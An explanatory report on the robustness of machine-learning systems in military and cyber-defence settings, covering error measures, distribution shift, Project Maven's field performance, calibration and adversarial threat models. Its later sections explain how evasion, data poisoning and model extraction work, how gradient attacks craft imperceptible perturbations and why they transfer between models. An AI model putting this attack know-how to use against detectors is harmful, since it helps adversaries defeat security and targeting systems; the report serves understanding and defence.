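# Robustness of machine-learning systems in security settings: what reliable behaviour across environments would require

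## What does it mean for a machine-learning system to be robust?

Robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning system maintains its performance when conditions differ from its training and testing conditions. It matters most where conditions change often and someone gains from changing them. Armed forces use machine learning to find vehicles in aerial images and to steer unmanned craft. Network defenders use it to separate malicious files and traffic from harmless ones. In both settings, the training data rarely come from the place where the system is used, and an opponent has a strong incentive to cause errors.

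The term "robustness" predates machine learning. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work on systems engineering, quotes a 2010 standard that describes it as the ability to "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". With ordinary software, an engineer can usually list the invalid inputs beforehand, such as a letter in a date field. But a photograph of a truck in snow is a valid input to a vehicle detector, and whether the detector finds the truck depends on its training rather than on any line of its code.

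### Training, testing and what a test score covers

A model is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a file, into an output, such as the label "vehicle". It has many adjustable values, called parameters, which start out more or less random. Training adjusts them using examples, such as photographs that people have labelled. An algorithm runs a batch of photographs through the model and computes the loss, a number that is large when the outputs are far from the labels. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the cycle many times. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, call this principle empirical risk minimisation. The algorithm lowers the model's average loss on the training examples, which serves as an estimate of its average loss on all the inputs it will later receive.

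That estimate can be far too optimistic, because a model with enough parameters can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones. So engineers hold back part of the labelled data from training as a test set and measure the error on that.

A test score, like an opinion poll, supports conclusions only about the population sampled. A larger random sample of Norwegian voters supports firmer conclusions about Norwegian voters, but no sample of them supports conclusions about Spanish voters. The corresponding assumption in machine learning is that the training examples, test examples and inputs in use are all drawn independently from one distribution, meaning one fixed pattern of what turns up and how often. When this assumption holds, the test score is a fair forecast of performance in use. When the inputs in use follow a different pattern (a distribution shift), the model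 may still do well, but the test score gives no grounds for expecting it to.

A model can handle some inputs that differ from its training data but not others. In a brief on adversarial examples for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Rudner and Toner give the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures. It will probably cope with similar pictures in colour, but it cannot label a fish correctly if it never saw one in training. Those two cases are easy to guess, though Rudner and Toner add that people cannot always intuit which inputs will be meaningfully different for the model. This makes it hard to tell, just by looking at the inputs, where a test score stops being valid.

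### Three ways to measure error

Write f for the model, x for an input and y for the right answer. The most familiar measure is the average error on one distribution P:

A(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ], with (x, y) drawn at random from P.

In words, A is the share of inputs from P that the model gets wrong. An ordinary test score estimates it.

Now suppose the model has to work in several environments. An environment is any set of conditions that produces inputs: a terrain, a season, a sensor, a network. Each environment e has its own distribution Pₑ, and E is the list of environments that matter. The worst error over environments is

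W(f) = the largest value, over all e in E, of Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ], with (x, y) drawn from Pₑ.

An opponent calls for another measure. Let Δ be the set of alterations open to that opponent, for instance a sticker that covers up to a twentieth of the picture, and write x + δ for the input x after the alteration δ. The worst-case error under attack is

V(f) = Pr[ f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ in Δ ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

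A robustness measure counts an input as an error if any permitted alteration would make the model fail on it. Madry, a researcher known for work on such attacks, used loss to contrast standard and robust training in the slides for a keynote talk. Standard training minimizes the expected loss on the original examples, while robust training minimizes the expected loss when each example is changed by whichever alteration δ in the permitted set Δ raises its loss the most.

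W and V both measure worst cases, but W averages over the inputs in the worst environment, while V lets an opponent choose a different alteration for each input. Suppose a detector errs on 1 in 100 unaltered desert images, and another 29 could each be altered in some permitted way that would make it err. Its average error in the desert is 1%, but its error is 30% against an opponent who finds those alterations, even if no single alteration works on more than a handful of images.

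A and W can differ without an opponent, because of the weather. Imagine a vehicle detector that errs on 1% of desert images and 40% of snow images. Its test set has 1,900 desert images and 100 snow images, so it makes 19 + 40 = 59 errors on 2,000 images, a test error of 2.95%. If an army then deploys the same detector where half of the images show snow, the expected error is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%, about seven times the test error. In snow, the worst environment, it is 40%.

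Two other imaginary detectors help to show what is going on. One errs on 5% of images everywhere, the other on 40% everywhere.

| Detector | Desert | Snow | Test set (95% desert) | Half-and-half deployment | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert specialist | 1% | 40% | 2.95% | 20.5% | 40% |
| Even detector | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Steadily poor detector | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

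A buyer who chooses by average accuracy on this test set will pick the desert specialist. Choosing by consistency rules out the specialist but gives no reason to prefer the even detector to the steadily poor one, since both are perfectly consistent. A low worst-environment error means that the error is low in every listed environment, and only the even detector in the table meets that standard.

Training to minimise average error pushes towards the specialist. On a mix of 95% desert and 5% snow, cutting the desert error from 2% to 1% lowers the average by 0.95 percentage points, which exactly offsets a rise in the snow error from 21% to 40%. Minimising the average therefore does not prevent that trade.

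The average can still be a good measure. If the army will see 95% desert and all errors are equally serious, the specialist makes fewer mistakes than the even detector, and this holds until snow makes up about a tenth of the images. The worst-environment figure also has a weakness, because it depends entirely on the list E. Adding one rare condition, such as a sandstorm at night, may set the figure for every candidate. The case for W is strongest where nobody can forecast the mix of environments or where an opponent can influence it, for example by waiting for snow after learning that the detector fails in it.

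A draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical test methods counts a change in the mix of inputs alone as a robustness problem (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its example is a system built for equal numbers of men and women speakers. If 80% of the speakers in use are men, the observed performance can change even though the system has not. The desert-and-snow detector is the same kind of case, with higher stakes.

### What the official definitions leave open

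NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", a definition taken from the trustworthiness vocabulary of ISO/IEC (2022). The text is a chapter of the risk-management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising. An earlier overview of test methods for neural networks, ISO/IEC (2021), has nearly the same definition but says "under any circumstances". The desert specialist could meet the 2022 definition, because the desert at noon and the desert at dusk are already a variety of circumstances. No system could meet the 2021 definition, especially as a note to it extends the circumstances to hardware failure. Neither ISO/IEC text gives a range of circumstances that a tester could work through.

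NIST adds that a robust system should also minimise harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. Rudner and Toner's overview of AI safety for CSET emphasises this requirement, defining robustness by whether a system "continues to operate within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings". A system can stay within safe limits without maintaining its performance, as when a detector returns "cannot tell" for every snow image and its operators know what to do with that answer. Anyone applying the CSET definition must still decide what the limits are and how unfamiliar a setting can be before the system is no longer expected to stay within them.

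The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and reaffirmed them in May 2021. The closest to robustness is "reliable", which calls for explicit, well-defined uses and for "testing and assurance within those defined uses" of a system's safety, security and effectiveness over its whole life. The programme office decides what the defined uses are. The principle includes no numerical standard and doesn't cover what should happen outside those uses, where an enemy will try to put the system. Emelia Probasco, comparing the principle with NIST's draft terms in a 2022 paper for CSET, objected that it merges three properties that engineers have to verify separately, and that the department's guidance omitted robustness altogether.

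A newer definition appears in *AI Forge*, a 2026 guide to a research programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. It defines adversarial robustness as the ability to maintain integrity and intended performance "even when under deliberate attack from a thinking adversary". The word "thinking" is useful because it excludes systems that can only survive a fixed list of old attacks. The definition omits what the adversary knows and can change, and how much loss of performance is tolerable. In the terms used above, it names V without giving Δ. *AI Forge* does tell researchers working on corrupted training data to be explicit about their threat models, which are statements of what an opponent knows, can change and wants.

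Ben Braiek and Khomh define a deployed model as robust if changes to the input, within a specified "domain of potential changes", do not push its performance below a permitted tolerance level. They argue that nobody can assess robustness in practice without specifying the range of changes, and that the tolerance has to depend on the use, so a model that supports clinical decisions can be allowed a far smaller drop in performance than a spam filter.

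A floor of this kind also rules out the steadily poor detector, which relative measures fail to do. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft includes a test that compares performance in expected and unexpected conditions and passes a system whose drop stays under a threshold. The steadily poor detector passes because its performance doesn't drop at all. Ben Braiek and Khomh list a robustness score that divides accuracy on changed inputs by accuracy on clean ones, where a value near one is good. The desert specialist scores about 0.61 (0.60 / 0.99), while the steadily poor detector scores a perfect 1. Such scores make sense only alongside a separate accuracy requirement.

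The ISO/IEC (2023) standard on mathematical proof methods, which calls robustness "inseparable from the domain" in which a network operates, sketches a specific definition for a face-detection system: faces at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically more than 70% of the face visible, and poorer performance when the camera looks from more than 30 degrees above. A similar definition for the vehicle detector might require no more than 5% error in desert and in snow, by daylight, from 500 to 2,000 metres up, with one named camera, against an opponent who can cover a tenth of the vehicle with netting but has no access to the model. This is clumsier than "a variety of circumstances", but a tester could check the claim and find it false.

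### Accuracy, reliability, resilience and calibration

Accuracy is how close a system's answers are to the true ones, measured under particular conditions. Robustness is how well that accuracy holds as the conditions change. NIST notes that the two can be in tension. In the table above, for example, the detector with more even accuracy across environments scores four points lower in the desert than the other.

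NIST, using the ISO/IEC vocabulary, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "for a given time interval, under given conditions". The definition concerns performance over time under fixed conditions. In an example Probasco gives for CSET, an algorithm correctly recognises mobile missile carriers 99.99% of the time. If that rate falls to 98% over the years, and the algorithm mistakes some buses for missile carriers or the reverse, it has become unreliable. The desert specialist could be reliable in this sense, with 1% error in the desert for a decade, and still be useless in Finland. Standards differ on how the two terms relate. The 2022 vocabulary lists robustness alongside reliability, while another ISO/IEC standard, on software quality, makes robustness a part of reliability.

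NIST describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, and includes the ability to degrade safely and gracefully when necessary. A detector that stops working in a dust storm and works again ten minutes later is resilient to dust but not robust to it.

Calibration concerns the confidence that many models report along with each answer. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. With c(x) for the confidence on input x, the condition is

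Pr[ f(x) = y, given that c(x) = p ] = p, for every value p that the model reports.

If a model is calibrated, nine in ten of the classifications it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate, since a detector that reports 60% confidence on every snow image and is right on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated on those images but misjudges four in ten. Calibration is useful because operators know when to doubt the model. Ben Braiek and Khomh make this point about uncertainty estimates generally, noting that people can leave doubtful predictions out of a decision.

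Calibration depends on the data distribution just as accuracy does. Suppose the desert specialist assigns 97% confidence to its answer on every image. On its test set it is right 97.05% of the time, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated. In the snow its confidence is still 97%, but it is right 60% of the time. Ben Braiek and Khomh warn that uncertainty estimates are unlikely to be dependable on unusual inputs, and recommend a separate check that flags such inputs first. With such a check, and an operator who takes over when it flags an input, the whole system (the model together with its sensors, software, safeguards and people) can be more robust than the model alone.

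### Three meanings of "proven"

Proposals to deploy only "proven" techniques are also ambiguous, because engineers use the word to mean supported by a theorem, by statistical evidence from tests, or by a record in use. The 2021 ISO/IEC overview divides assessment methods into similar categories: formal, statistical and empirical.

A theorem covers every case in a stated set, including cases nobody has tested. Testing them all is infeasible, since even a small colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 256 to the power of 30,000 possible versions. The 2023 standard from ISO/IEC reserves the word "proving" for this kind of formal analysis and says that statistics can only demonstrate. The standard's method is to describe the network as a mathematical function, state the requirement exactly and run a solver or similar tool, which returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A typical requirement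 is local, for example that if the model correctly labels one photograph "car", it must give the same label to every rotation of that photograph by up to 5 degrees. A proof of this doesn't cover other photographs or other changes, such as fog. Global guarantees, which cover all possible inputs, are harder to state because nobody can define in terms of pixels what counts as a picture of a car.

A statistical demonstration covers a broader range of conditions but with less certainty. Testers draw a sample from the conditions of interest, count the errors and calculate a plausible range for the true error rate. In the example, 40 errors on 100 snow images are consistent with a true error rate on snow of about 30% to 50%. This estimate applies only to the conditions sampled. It would not cover another snowfield photographed with another camera, or an opponent who searches for inputs that cause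 errors, because those inputs are not a random sample.

When people call an aircraft engine proven, they usually mean that it has a good record in use. Such a record is valuable because it reflects real conditions, including those that no planner thought to list. The closest equivalent in the ISO/IEC overview is the field trial, which tests a new system in the actual situations for which its makers intend it. However, a record covers only the conditions that happened to occur. Ten good years in the desert are no evidence about performance in snow, and ten years without a capable enemy are weak evidence about performance in war. Somebody also has to find out which outputs were wrong, which is hard when the system missed a vehicle that nobody else noticed. A record also belongs to one version of a model, so retraining puts the record's relevance in doubt.

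All three kinds of evidence exist for aircraft. In their overview for CSET, Rudner and Toner wrote that the mathematics of fields such as control theory lets engineers validate a complex physical system and guarantee an extremely low chance of failure. Machine learning, they wrote, had no comparable way to produce such guarantees. According to the ISO/IEC overview, no single current method assesses robustness as a whole, so evaluators have to combine several partial indicators. A vendor who calls a detector "proven" may therefore be making a true claim about rotations of 5 degrees, 2,000 test images, or a decade in the desert, but none of those claims would reduce the 40% error in the snow.

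## Why do systems fail when the place, sensor or season changes?

### A missile detector and Project Maven

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental missile-recognition program. Its training data came from one sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. In Defense One's report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson put the program's accuracy on the new data at "maybe about 25 percent" and its confidence in its answers at 90%. He blamed the training data.

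The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it's impossible to tell from Simpson's account which change caused the failure. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing an experiment. If the figures are even roughly right, an operator who relied on the program's stated confidence would have been wrong about three times in four.

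Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone video, put its first algorithms into use in December 2017, on video from small ScanEagle drones. The algorithms had been trained on thousands of hours of archived footage from the Middle East. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time a few days into the trial, and about 80% of the time just over a week in, after several updates. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said that the new location differed slightly from the training footage, with more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. He wanted the first five days of a deployment to be spent refining the algorithm.

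Maven's deputy chief, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, described the retraining process in C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018). When the software mistook a palm tree for a person, an analyst pressed a "train AI" button, which saved the video frames on either side of the mistake. People relabelled those frames, the developer retrained the model on them, and the team sent the new version back to the field, sometimes within a day. Floyd counted six retrainings in five days in Africa Command, while Government Executive reported six in about eight days in the Middle East. The two accounts may concern different sites, since Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, places the December start in Somalia as well as in Iraq and Syria.

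Maven's first users in Somalia were less impressed than the official figures suggest. Katrina Manson, a journalist who published a book on Maven in 2026, said in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that the model assessed each video frame separately, so its detections flickered on and off and the analysts soon stopped using it. They returned to it after some tuning, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the model's detections were wrong. This figure and the 80% accuracy figure could both be correct if they measure different things. For example, if software finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also marks 90 rocks and bushes as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 90 of its 170 detections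 are false. Neither account gives the counts needed to check whether this explains the difference.

Manson told The Wire China that algorithms which had become good enough in the desert later fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell when a tank had lost its turret. Detection scores there fell to between 10% and 30%, and recovered only after the Americans gathered new satellite images and had the vendors retrain the algorithms.

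The best-known figures come from an early 2024 Bloomberg report, which *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results* (York, 2024) relayed that April. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, dropping to 30% in snow. (Air Force Times, which attributes the numbers to Pentagon data, gives "below 30%" for bad weather and poor visibility generally.) The 84% is useful because the project had struggled for years without a human baseline. But there is no figure for soldiers in snow, who presumably also do worse, or for how often Maven mistakes something else for a tank.

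Official statements since then have mostly been about speed and scale. In Breaking Defense (2025), the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, said that one targeting cell had cut its timelines from hours to minutes in an exercise. More than 100,000 personnel now use the wider Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon and Palantir, the main contractor, declined to comment on the system's performance in the Iran war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The comparison with soldiers is more than two years old, and the current software may be considerably better at identifying tanks.

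### Spurious features and gaps in the training data

Training lowers a model's average loss on the training examples, and it can use any pattern that helps. Some of these patterns are spurious features, which predict the right answer in the training data but not in other environments. Suppose that a model could label 90% of its training images correctly from a vehicle's outline, or 97% from fresh tyre tracks. Training favours the tracks because they cut the error from 10% to 3%. If snow then hides the tracks, a model that relies on them alone will label every image "no vehicle". It will be wrong on half the images if half contain vehicles, although the outline would still have worked. A test set from the same week of filming as the training data would not have exposed the problem, because it shows the same tracks.

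The usual illustration of this failure probably never happened, according to Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects decades of contradictory versions. In the story, an army network meant to tell tanks from empty forest learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. A similar story, about a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, describes a real system, but its makers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. Gwern accepts that biased data sets are a real problem but thinks the tank story exaggerates it.

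Radar images of military vehicles offer a better-documented case. The standard public collection, MSTAR, dates from a US military programme of the 1990s. In the usual test, a model learns ten types of vehicle from images taken at 17 degrees above the horizontal, then has to recognise them at 15 degrees. *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images* (Chen et al., 2016) reports 99.1% accuracy on that test. Accuracy was still 96.1% on a four-vehicle test at 30 degrees, a much larger change of angle.

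Networks score well on the MSTAR radar images partly because they use the ground around the vehicles. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Noncausality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, pointed out that the background's radar texture correlates with the type of vehicle in both the training and test images. They measured the effect with Shapley values, a method that removes regions of an image in many combinations and credits each region with its average effect on the output. The background contributed to recognition by an amount that varied with the network's design. A score of 99% on MSTAR is therefore weak evidence that a network would recognise the same vehicles on different ground.

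A gap in the training data can do similar harm even without a misleading cue. If no training image shows a tank without its turret, training does not determine what the model will output for such a tank. In the Defense One report, Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, attributes this brittleness to too much data from one vantage point and too little from other angles, distances or conditions.

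Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of such changes with *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten data sets in which the shift comes from real use, such as a new hospital, a new camera location or a later year. In one data set, models that looked for tumours in tissue images were 93.2% accurate on slides from the hospitals that supplied the training data and 70.3% accurate on slides from another hospital. The satellite data set is closer to Maven's work. Models were trained to identify 62 kinds of building and land use in images taken before 2013, then tested on images from 2016 onwards. Their average accuracy was 53.0%, but in the worst region, Africa, it was 32.3%.

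### Equal test scores, different results in the field

If every model loses accuracy in a new place, a buyer might still hope that the one with the best test score remains the best choice. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a good deal of support for this in *Accuracy on the Line*. They compared a wide range of models under familiar and new conditions, including the satellite images from WILDS, and the two accuracies often fell close to a straight line:

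Φ⁻¹(accuracy in new conditions) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy in familiar conditions) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. Suppose the line has slope a = 1 and intercept b = −1. A model with 84% accuracy in familiar conditions then gets 50% in the new ones, and a model with 97.7% gets 84%. Both models become less accurate, but their ranking stays the same. Finding a and b requires labelled data from the new place, so the line cannot predict a model's accuracy in snow from its accuracy in the desert alone.

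Higher accuracy in familiar conditions does not always go with higher accuracy in new ones. Miller and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two on the tissue slides. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney et al., 2023) shows cases in which models with higher familiar accuracy did worse in new conditions, so keeping only the top scorers would discard the best models for the field. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) argues that averaging over a test set can produce the linear trend. Within standard test sets, it identifies coherent groups of images, sometimes more than half of the set, on which models with better familiar scores were less accurate, as would be expected if those models relied more on spurious features.

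Models with the same test score can perform differently in a new environment. Many settings of a network's parameters fit the training data about equally well, and chance events in training, such as the random starting values, decide which one the algorithm reaches. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random numbers. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They also found that models grading eye disease from photographs of the retina could match on the ordinary test but perform differently on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

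These findings are more compatible than they seem. The line describes a trend across models of very different quality, but the models a buyer shortlists usually have nearly the same score, so the trend offers little help in choosing between them. The choice then depends on differences that only a test with the new camera or in the new season can reveal.

### Confidence that stays high

The Air Force detector's 90% confidence is easier to understand from the way most classifiers calculate confidence. The network gives each possible answer a score, z, and a formula converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1. With two possible answers, the confidence in the first is

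c = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)).

A classifier calculates its confidence by comparing the scores it gives to each label, without accounting for how closely the image resembles its training data. With two labels, a score lead of 2.2 always gives 90% confidence. Training also tends to widen these leads, since a larger lead for the correct label lowers the loss. A missile seen from overhead can then produce as large a lead for the wrong label as one seen from the side produces for the right label.

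In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on increasingly distorted images. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion increased, and calibration on the original test set poorly predicted calibration on the distorted images. Combining several separately trained networks gave the best results under distortion.

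Maven's operators could set the software to flag only objects of which it was at least 80% confident, Floyd said, or lower the threshold to 20% to catch things a person might miss. The 80% setting makes sense as long as the software is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. If the Air Force detector had reported 90% confidence in every answer, an 80% threshold would have let all of them through.

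### What large pretrained models have changed

Many of these experiments used models trained on one fairly narrow collection of images. Models pretrained on huge amounts of web data lose much less accuracy under some kinds of change. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early example, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP and an older network both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and the older network scored 25.2%.

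To test how much of that gain is a real ability to handle novelty, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on web images after removing the drawings, paintings and other styles that appear in the tests (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). Much of the advantage disappeared, so pretraining helps largely because a web-sized collection already contains the "new" conditions. This helps a vehicle detector in winter, because images of snow are plentiful online, but it helps less with recognising a foreign missile launcher in radar images, which are not.

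*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux et al., 2025) brings together 100 object-detection data sets on subjects that are uncommon in pretraining data. Leading vision-language models, which take an image and a written description of what to find, scored below 2% on difficult medical images when they had no examples to learn from.

For language models, the environment includes the wording of a request and whatever surrounds it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either as one complete instruction or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) replaced the correct option in 68 medical exam questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the right choice. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points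 for the steadiest model and 38 for the least steady. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could substantially alter the response a model recommended in a simulated crisis.

Newer models are available and may well be steadier, but higher scores on standard exams would not show this, because each of these studies compared a model with itself on the same task. The spread of results in the medical study suggests that the weakness varies a lot between models and is not inherent in the technology.

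An algorithm that lacks context can also produce a flawed military plan. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an experiment in which an algorithm produced a course of action in 10 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for a person. But some of its proposals used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

### Why military data make the problem worse

Armed forces often can't collect the data they need to fix a failure in new conditions, whereas a company whose driverless car fails in snow can send cars out to film snow. The Defense One report notes that Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians and streetlights. The images that do exist tend to be of one kind, such as overhead views, because people on the battlefield had no use for other kinds.

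A large collection effort doesn't guarantee reliable performance. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team began gathering images of Chinese vessels in 2023 and eventually showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview with Bateman, she was more cautious, saying the algorithms could sometimes recognise one. Some of the algorithms use video from boats with a single camera, and a drop of sea spray can interrupt their tracking.

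Data that a force already owns can be just as hard to use. Maven's founders had several years of drone video, but it sat in cupboards in a format their systems could not read. Secrecy rules and proprietary formats keep other data separate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Someone also has to label the data. In 2018 Floyd praised the airmen who labelled images while they waited for security clearances. Manson's sources remembered the volunteers as inconsistent and said some scrawled expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

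Above all, wars happen in new places and change how things there look. Tanks lose their turrets, and crews hide their vehicles even when they aren't trying to fool software. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Regular checks help only if they are frequent enough to catch such changes. In 2024 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a leading user of Maven, was testing and adjusting its algorithms every 90 days, according to AFCEA, and winter can arrive between two tests. Retraining can be faster, and Manson describes overnight retraining work in the first weeks of the Ukraine war. But the team used images of Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, which it could not have had before the invasion began.

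## What changes when an opponent chooses the inputs?

A new season or sensor makes a model fail by accident, but an opponent can search for inputs that make it fail and then use only those. A test score doesn't measure how hard such inputs are to find.

Suppose a detector misses 1% of malicious files. An attacker who can make many variants of one file, and check each against a copy of the detector, needs only one miss. If every variant had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of N would get through is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63% for 100 variants and 95% for 300. Real variants are not independent, and if the detector relies on something they all share, it may catch all 300. But a real attacker can also learn from each attempt. Once a variant gets through, the attacker can send it to every network that uses the detector. The miss rate on that file is 100%, even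 though 1% remains a correct estimate for malware in general.

A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of the average error A but reveal little about V, the worst-case error under attack. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, Hoffman (2021) considers network defence an especially hard setting because attackers can probe continuously and learn from one another's successes, whereas engagements with autonomous weapons are episodic.

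### Threat models

V has no definite value until someone specifies what the opponent knows, can do and wants. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, uses the terms black-box, gray-box and white-box for attacks with increasing access to the model. In a black-box attack, the opponent has only a general idea of how the model works. In a gray-box attack, the opponent can also submit inputs and see the outputs, and in a white-box attack, the opponent has the parameters and the code. A useful threat model also limits the opponent's resources, such as the number of queries or the amount of computation.

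Attackers also differ in their goals. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) sets out the concerns of a working group from the US defence and intelligence agencies. In network defence, it says, an attacker may want to pass off malicious activity as harmless, or to cause so many false alarms that the model becomes useless. An attacker may also want one particular error because of how the wider system will react to it. For a vehicle detector, the equivalents would be hiding a tank, filling the operators' screens with tanks that aren't there, and drawing a missile towards a decoy.

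Opponents can interfere at different stages of a model's life:

- Deception at the time of use, often called evasion, leaves the model alone and changes what it receives.
- Data poisoning corrupts the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.
- Extraction uses a model's outputs to build an approximate copy of it, or to infer what was in its training data.

Extraction mainly helps an attacker by turning a black-box problem into something close to a white-box one, since the attacker can practise on the copied model without anyone noticing. It causes no errors by itself. Shipp and colleagues observed that many studies dealt mainly with evasion, although the rest of the process, from data collection onwards, also needed protection.

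### How small changes add up

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Let each value run from 0 to 1. A linear model multiplies every value by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with n = 150,528.

Say that a positive score means "vehicle" and a negative one "no vehicle". The opponent may shift each value by at most ε = 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record. The worst direction lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, so that all the shifts push the score the same way. If the weights have an average size of m = 0.01, the score moves by

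ε · m · n = (1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9.

In the two-label confidence formula given earlier, a score lead of 2.2 for "vehicle" means 90% confidence. Subtracting 5.9 leaves a lead of −3.7, or about 98% confidence in "no vehicle", although the picture looks the same to a person.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because most of the shifts cancel out. If every weight has size m = 0.01 and each of the n input values moves up or down by ε = 1/255 at random, the score typically changes by ε · m · √n, or about 0.015. Shifting every value in the worst direction changes the score nearly 400 times as much. Passing a test with a noisy sensor is therefore very weak evidence that a detector can resist an opponent.

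The formula ε · m · n comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which tested the idea on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Shifting each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range raised the error to 99%, though people could still read the digits. A neural network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of images altered this way wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

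A deep network has no single list of weights, but the gradient serves a similar purpose near any given image. It is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, showing how quickly the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the parameters, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The calculation is efficient enough to make training large networks practical, so attacking them also takes little computation, at least for someone who has the parameters.

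The success of gradient attacks on deep networks is much better established than the reason for it. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail because they behave like linear models. The arithmetic above is exact for a linear model and shows how tiny changes can add up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity by tracing how a network's output changed along a straight line from an image. For the networks tested, the output was considerably less linear in the attack direction than in a random one, which contradicts Goodfellow's explanation. Hoffman describes another explanation, that adversarial examples exploit patterns that do help prediction, as snow helps a model tell wolves from huskies.

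### Why attacks often transfer

An adversarial input that causes one model to err often does the same to another trained separately for the same task. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this happens because models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so changing an input in a direction that causes errors in one is likely to cause errors in the other. The change can work on the second model even if it points only partly in the direction that would harm that model most, provided it is large enough.

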